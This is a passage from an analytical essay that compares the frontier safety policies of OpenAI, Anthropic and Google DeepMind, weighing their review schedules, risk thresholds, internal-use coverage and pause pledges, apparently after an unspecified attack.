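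All this was less obvious beforehand than it may seem now. The six-monthly check has three exceptions that OpenAI judges for itself, so it looks at least as weak as the internal-use clause, but it did no known harm. If the six months run from publication, the first check was not due until late November, so OpenAI had no check to skip before the attack. If a released model had caused an accident after OpenAI skipped an update, the same reviewers would now be calling the six-monthly check the obvious gap. Someone who objected to every weak clause in June would have been right to include internal use, but would have had no good way to tell which clause would matter first.

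### How Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's plans compare

Google DeepMind's list is better than OpenAI's because it has a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation or cyberattack, but it explains more of its reasoning. Neither Google's plan nor Anthropic's makes a model's release depend on a search for unlisted hazards, though Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders something to check. Google's plan is stronger than OpenAI's when something new appears, because it covers some high-risk internal use and provides for an early review. Anthropic reports more often than OpenAI, but its pledge to pause is now conditional. OpenAI deals best with missing tests, because under its lower-bound clause, staff are to expect abilities that their tests did not find, while Google can clear a model because it has reached none of the listed thresholds. The three are about equal on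 the last question, because each judges for itself whether it has met its own conditions.
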